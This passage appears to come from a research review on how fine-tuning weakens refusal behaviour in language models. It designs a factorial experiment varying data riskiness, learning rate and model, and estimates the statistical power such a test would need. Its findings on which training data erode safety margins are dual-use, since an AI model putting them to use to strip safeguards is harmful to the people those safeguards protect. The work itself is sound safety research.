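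Orca is also a problem for the claim that training does damage "regardless of the data". If training on Orca does not lower the refusal margin at all, more training on it should do no damage either, and the claim is too strong. A small experiment could test this by training Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Orca examples, with any refusals removed, using Guo and colleagues' settings. If the model still refused harmful requests, the choice of data would matter even under harsh training.

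### The experiment that would test it

A proper test would be a factorial experiment, trying every combination of data, training settings and model. Published studies cover parts of this design. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado test every combination of two ways of replaying safety examples, three task orders and two models. They repeat one order with three random seeds and measure both over-refusal and task scores, but they do not vary the learning rate or the riskiness of the task data. *DataRx* tests every combination of two learning rates, seven tasks and three models, but its tasks differ in many ways, so it cannot isolate the effect of risky examples within a dataset.

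The missing experiment would use four datasets of equal size: the highest-ranked Alpaca examples, the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples, a random sample of Alpaca, and Orca examples with refusals removed. It would train Llama 2 chat, Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model on each dataset at three learning rates. The examples should be ranked with a method that has worked on newer models, such as the two-sided score or the compliance score from *DataShield*. The researchers would need to measure harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests, general knowledge and how well each model had learned its training data.

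Researchers comparing datasets would need to test each model at several points in training. Wang and colleagues found that the damage from one of their harmless datasets appeared early and then largely faded, while the damage from another was still substantial after 300 steps. A single test could rank either dataset as more damaging, depending on when it was run.

The result to look for is an interaction. If $R$ is the rate of harmful answers, it is

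$$\big(R_{\text{high, gentle}} - R_{\text{low, gentle}}\big) - \big(R_{\text{high, harsh}} - R_{\text{low, harsh}}\big),$$

where "high" and "low" refer to the riskiness of the examples. The reconciliation predicts a large positive number, provided that the gentle setting is strong enough for the model to learn something. If only the data matter, both differences should be large and about equal. If any training will do, both should be close to zero.

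Several seeds are essential because the interaction is calculated from four averages, each of them noisy. In the runs by He and colleagues, the standard deviation between seeds was often around 10 points. The nine-point spread that Fraser and colleagues found came from training on a whole dataset. With a standard deviation of 10 points and $n$ runs per combination, the standard error of the interaction is $20/\sqrt{n}$ points. That is about 9 points with 5 runs and 4.5 with 20, so an experiment with five runs per combination would reliably detect only a very large interaction.

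Twenty runs for each of the 36 combinations would make 720 runs. That is feasible because each run is short. Hsiung and colleagues report that five epochs on 100 examples take about three minutes, so the training would take roughly 36 hours on similar hardware, not counting the time needed to judge the answers.
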